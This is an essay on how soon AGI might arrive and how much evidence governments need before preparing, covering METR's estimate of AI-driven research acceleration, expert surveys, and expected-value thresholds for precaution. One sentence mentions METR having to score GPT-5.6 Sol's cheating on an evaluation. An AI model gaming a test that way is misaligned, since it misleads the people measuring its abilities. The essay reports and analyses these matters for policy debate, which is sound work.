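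The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The main result, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

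Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes this as a sign that AI may soon improve itself without human help. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says a naive extrapolation puts such self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR itself warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

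Some of the speed-up has other explanations. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speed-up.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. If researchers were 12 times as productive and nothing else limited progress, the models should be improving about 12 times as fast, not twice as fast. Either the staff overestimate the benefit, or research depends heavily on things AI hasn't sped up, such as the computing power for experiments.

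OpenAI's experience gives less support to the idea that the trend is steepening. The daily running time of its coding agents rose elevenfold per researcher, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. Yet OpenAI measured progress on the Capabilities Index at 16.4 points a year, only slightly above Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the industry. According to the Russian article, staff said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although one pretraining specialist credited an agent with important ones. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

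AI therefore quite likely already speeds up AI research, by an uncertain amount that may be well under a factor of two. This is a good reason to take the four-month doubling time more seriously than the seven-month one, but it is weaker evidence that doublings will keep getting shorter. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting from four months, infinitely many would fit into 40 months, so the shortening has to stop at some point.

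### Why seven years?

Bouchard asks why the evidence should point to AGI within seven years rather than 17, 70 or 170. When AlphaGo won in 2016, someone could also have said that progress was fast enough to bring AGI within seven years. Bouchard also cites the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that extending a trend without explaining its cause amounts to believing in magic.

Deutsch's standard is too strict for short-term forecasts. METR's trend continued through several changes of method, and extending it in 2025 would have given better forecasts than many experts made. A theory matters more for longer forecasts, because it can show when a cause of progress will run out. For example, the cheap expansion of reinforcement learning can explain both why progress sped up and why it might slow again.

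A proponent can answer Bouchard's question for software tasks. Year-long tasks are seven doublings away, and each doubling takes four to seven months. The question is much harder for AGI, because nobody knows which horizon, at which success rate and on which tasks, would amount to AGI. Someone who requires 50% success on METR's tasks can justify a date before 2030, while someone who requires 80% success at real research could use OpenAI's figures to argue for 2031 or 2046. There is no trend to extend for abilities that have hardly improved, such as retaining what a model learns at work.

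At that point forecasters have to use judgement. *AI 2027* acknowledges that its forecast rests substantially on intuition. A sceptic who says 70 years relies on intuition at least as much, so this isn't a reason to ignore the forecast. But the date is less certain than the precision of the charts may suggest.

### What experts predict

If the date depends on judgement, it is reasonable to check how good people's past judgements have been. In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* cites this as a warning sign for people who expect AGI soon.

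In the replies, one commenter says that respondents who chose "unlikely" when "very unlikely" was available may well have meant a chance above 10%. Another answers that people attach very different numbers to such words. The survey also asked about scaling as a route to AGI, not about when AGI would arrive. Someone who gives scaling a 15% chance of producing AGI by 2033, and other approaches a 10% chance if scaling fails, counts as a doubter in the survey but must still put the total chance of AGI by that date at 23.5%. The result is good evidence that most of these experts rejected the third premise in 2025, but much weaker evidence of when they expected AGI.

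Survey answers about dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but when asked about machines being able to do every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

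The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey used its much stricter economic definition of AGI. Experts gave a median year of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert considered arrival before 2100 80% likely, so their forecasts imply an overall chance of AGI by 2050 that is nearer 40% than 50%. On the same assumption, people with strong forecasting records gave a median of 2047. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

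In July 2026, the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a short list of tests, and October 2032 for the first "general" one. The harder question also requires the system to assemble a model car, a physical task that the Forecasting Research Institute leaves out. The Metaculus forecasters' date for AGI moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025, then moved slightly earlier by the summer of 2026.

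The AI Futures Project has a mixed record. Its forecasts focus on when AI will automate coding and then AI research, which could happen well before AGI in the broader sense. Its central date was 2028 when it published *AI 2027* and had moved to 2029 by the end of 2025. Mowshowitz thinks the speed-up at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario. Naam finds that the original scenario overestimated, by a factor of more than a hundred, the length of the real tasks that AI can now complete.

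Experts have tended to underestimate how fast benchmark scores would rise, while some people who predicted early dates for AGI have had to postpone them. Both errors would occur if models were improving faster on tests than at the work the tests are supposed to represent. A forecaster who corrects only the first error, by moving AGI dates closer each time models master a benchmark, is likely to make the second one worse.

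## How much proof is needed before acting

A government that can't tell whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2060 still has to decide whether to prepare for it. It can have good reason to prepare without good reason to believe that AGI is near, because the decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Cheap preparation is worthwhile under most of the probabilities people give in this debate. Expensive or restrictive measures are harder to justify, often because nobody knows whether they would work.

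### The cost of being wrong

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We need to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

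The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) applies the idea to studies of whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in animals. A false positive makes dioxins look more dangerous than they are and leads to unnecessary regulation that costs industry money. A false negative leads to too little regulation and harms public health. For any given test, a stricter standard of evidence reduces false positives but allows more false negatives. Reducing both requires a better study, and even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

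Researchers make some of these choices where policymakers can't see them. Pathologists have examined the rat liver slides from one influential dioxin study at least three times, with different results. The third time, seven experts had to settle their disagreements by majority vote. METR had to make a similar choice about how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

One objection to Rudner is that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that saying a hypothesis has probability p means accepting another hypothesis, namely that its probability is p. This reply is weak, because a forecaster can report a degree of belief without claiming to have established anything. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but maintains that scientists who advise policymakers can't avoid value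 judgments. For example, an adviser who has to call AGI either "likely" or "unlikely" must decide which word to use when the case is doubtful.

The stakes affect how much evidence we should demand before acting, but they are not evidence about when AGI will arrive. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2032 shouldn't report 30% because AGI would be dangerous, or zero because preparing for it would be expensive.

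### When preparing is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that AGI arrives by some date, C the cost of preparing, and L the loss that preparation would prevent if AGI did arrive. Preparing costs C whatever happens and saves L with probability p, so on average it is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C. In other words:

p > C ÷ L

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a government could spend $1 billion on preparation that would prevent $100 billion of damage if AGI arrived by 2036. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of AGI by then is above 1%. Davidson's starting probability of 4.6% is well above this, so someone could think AGI very unlikely by 2036 and still support the spending. A probability of 0.1%, Bouchard's upper limit for 2032, would be too low to justify it.

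L is only the part of the damage that preparation would prevent. If AGI would do $1 trillion of damage and preparation would prevent a tenth of it, L is $100 billion. Nobody knows L, so the rule has to use an average of its possible values, weighted by probability. The table shows how this changes the answer.

| What the $1 billion would do if AGI arrived | Average loss prevented | Probability of AGI needed |
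|---|---|---|
| Prevent $100 billion of damage | $100 billion | 1% |
| Prevent $10 billion or $190 billion, equally likely | $100 billion | 1% |
| Prevent $10 billion (90% chance) or $1 trillion (10%) | $109 billion | 0.9% |
| Prevent $10 billion (90%), prevent $1 trillion (5%) or cause $1 trillion (5%) | $9 billion | 11% |

Uncertainty about the loss doesn't change the threshold if the average stays the same. In the third row, the most likely result alone would give a threshold of 10%, but the small chance of preventing a disaster lowers it to 0.9%. In the last row, preparation is as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one, and the threshold rises to 11%.

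The rule compares preparing now with never preparing, but a government could also wait for a warning. Let w be the chance that, if AGI is coming, a clear warning arrives early enough to prepare, and assume there are no false alarms. A government that waits then pays C if AGI comes with a warning and loses L if it comes without one. Preparing now is better than waiting if:

p > C ÷ (w × C + (1 − w) × L)

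With a cost of $1 billion and a loss of $100 billion, the threshold is about 2% if w is 50%, and about 9% if w is 90%. At a probability of 4.6%, the government should therefore prepare now if w is 50%, but wait if w is 90%.

### Precaution without proof

In *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people shouldn't count on a warning, because important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists in the field. One reader objected that AI has had the opposite problem, since people had been saying it was ten years away since before the reader was born.

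Yudkowsky expects no event to serve as a fire alarm for AGI, because people don't agree on what would show that it is close. In a passage quoted in *What’s a fire alarm for?*, he says that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but that an alarm lets people leave without embarrassment. He cites an experiment in which students alone in a room responded to signs of fire 75% of the time. He thinks people in groups hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish.

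This prediction has held up well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as things people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, and notes that AI achieved them without most people concluding that AGI was near. But people would probably disagree about the signs whether AGI was five years away or fifty. The lack of an agreed alarm is therefore a reason not to rely on waiting for one, but it is very little evidence that AGI is near.

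The AI researcher Oren Etzioni takes the opposite view, that "canaries" will give warning of AGI, like the birds miners once used to detect gas. A reader's summary in *New article from Oren Etzioni* points out that this works only if the canaries collapse well before AGI arrives, so a warning that comes too late to act on doesn't count towards w.

The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a simpler case for precaution in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026). He asks whether philosophers who dismiss the risk from AI believe that it is negligible or that we should ignore it even if it isn't, and he considers both positions unreasonable. He thinks anyone who is suitably uncertain should give superintelligence at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. He also holds that a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent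 research and precautions.

This is a strong argument for research, which costs little compared with what is at stake. It is less useful for choosing precautions, because we can't tell from a 1% risk which measures would reduce it.

### Evidence in the ordinary sense

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a January 2026 post written for the effective altruism movement, argues that policy and charity should rest on studies that have survived scrutiny and replication. Stories about the future don't meet this standard, and neither do models that forecasters build for a single argument. The post compares such models to the budgets that local politicians draw up for a railway. Supporters get the answer they want by assuming that many drivers will switch to trains, and opponents get theirs by assuming that few will.

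One critic replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and that no cause should face a special burden of proof. The critic gave the example of a stock that will probably return between 1% and 2%, which is more predictable than one that will probably return between 0% and 10%, but isn't a better investment for that reason. The author answered that the real alternative to spending on AI is spending on a cause with proven benefits. This is a good point about charity, where C must include the good the money would have done elsewhere. But it only raises the threshold for acting, and doesn't justify ignoring weaker evidence.

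Another objection in the replies concerns the optimiser's curse. People who pick the cause with the highest estimated benefit tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, especially if the estimates are very uncertain. A commenter suggested as a rule of thumb that if one cause is ten times less certain than another, it should count for 100 times less. The standard correction takes the amount by which an estimate exceeds the average and multiplies it by:

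v ÷ (v + s²)

Here v is the variance of the true benefits across causes, and s is the typical error in the estimate. An error ten times as large makes s² 100 times as large, so the discount approaches a factor of 100 when both errors are much larger than the real differences between causes. But if v is 1 and the errors are 0.1 and 1, the multipliers are 0.99 and 0.5, so the less certain cause loses only about half its weight relative to the other.

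Demanding replicated studies would also keep a government from ever preparing for AGI or anything else without precedent, because nobody can replicate the arrival of AGI in advance. The government would avoid every false positive by accepting every false negative. Douglas considers it implausible to care about only one of these errors.

The post's author doesn't go that far, and accepts preparing for hypothetical AI threats as part of *huoltovarmuus*, Finland's policy of keeping critical services running in unexpected crises. The author's reason is that this work costs little and could matter enormously in a crisis, which is also the reasoning behind the threshold rule. The author and Chappell therefore disagree mainly about costly measures aimed specifically at AI. The author's best argument against these measures is that most wouldn't work and some might do harm. If that is true, L is small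 or even negative, and a higher probability of AGI doesn't help the case for them.

### Measures that pay off either way

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the threshold rule for AI risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), they argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, so estimates of it are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

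They recommend policies that would help whichever forecast is right, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The threshold rule shows why these are attractive. If a measure brings a benefit B even without AGI, the probability it needs falls to:

(C − B) ÷ L

If the government's $1 billion goes to computer security and prevents $800 million of damage from ordinary attacks, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.2%. If the spending prevents $1 billion of ordinary damage, it pays for itself even without AGI, and people who disagree about the forecast can agree on the policy.

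Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI. They accept that it might help contain a superintelligence, but it would leave many applications dependent on the same few models. One flaw could then affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Some of their recommendations also fail their test. They favour competition and openly released models, and admit that both might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice is reasonable only if a superintelligence is unlikely to arrive before anyone can change course, so they too rely on a rough estimate of probability.

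A rough probability can be enough to decide whether to act. In 2021, Davidson put the probability of AGI by 2036 at between 1% and 18%. That range is precise enough to justify a measure that requires a probability of at least 0.5% and to rule out one that requires at least 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism about such estimates is more persuasive for the probability that AGI would cause a catastrophe, because there is no comparable historical record to start from.

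The Knight Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* answers a writer who thinks AI's emergent capabilities justify restrictions on what companies can release. The commentator Stephen Downes, who doesn't really agree with the essay, summarises its three objections to extraordinary interventions: they restrict activity because of harms that haven't happened yet, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. Only the first objection is about lack of evidence, so the other two would still apply even if AGI were certain to arrive.

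People with very different forecasts support some of the same measures. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal presented by LawAI, starts from a real possibility that AI will transform the world within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It concludes that governments should keep their options open and build the capacity to act. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but says their policy conclusions may be correct. But it also says the United States and its allies should keep control of AI's direction, which may be hard to combine with releasing powerful models openly.

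### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Under the threshold rule, a big enough imaginary disaster could justify almost any expense, because a large enough L makes C ÷ L smaller than any given probability above zero. Critics compare this to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager, which holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a good reason to believe in God. The January post says a creationist could argue in the same way, by treating the existence of life as weak evidence of a designer and relying on the high stakes to make up for that weakness.

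The objection is strong when the probabilities are tiny. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a quintillion from one in a sextillion, yet choosing one over the other changes the expected benefit of a precaution a thousandfold. There may also be an equally tiny chance that the precaution causes the disaster, which would cancel that benefit.

The probabilities that people state for AGI are much larger than one in a quintillion. People routinely insure against risks as likely as Davidson's 4.6%, Chappell's 1% and even Bouchard's 0.1%. They can also revise these estimates in response to evidence, which they can't do with a chance of one in a quintillion. According to the forum reader, even Etzioni wouldn't call it a Pascal's wager if the probability were more than tiny.

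But the chance that a precaution will prevent a catastrophe is lower than the chance of AGI, because AGI would also have to be on course to cause a catastrophe and the precaution would have to work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI has a 4.6% chance of arriving by 2036, that it would then have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a research programme would have a 1% chance of preventing that catastrophe. The programme's overall chance of preventing a catastrophe is about 1 in 22,000.

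Governments act on smaller risks than that. Douglas reports that American regulators set the acceptable lifetime risk of cancer from some chemicals at one in a million. But across 300 million people, that risk means about 300 cases of cancer, so the benefit of regulation is fairly predictable. The research programme would almost certainly prevent nothing, and its value would rest on a small chance of preventing something terrible.

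A single donor's chance of making the difference is smaller still, so some people justify donating by counting everyone who might ever live. One commenter on the January post mentions the idea that a one-in-a-quintillion chance of reducing the risk of extinction could be worth 100 lives, which requires about 10²⁰ future people. The commenter worries that anyone who accepts this reasoning has a reason to keep quiet about their doubts, since voicing them could seem as bad as letting 100 people die. Pascal's problem does arise here, because the conclusion depends almost entirely on a guess about the distant future, but a government deciding whether to hire more AI specialists doesn't need to make that guess.
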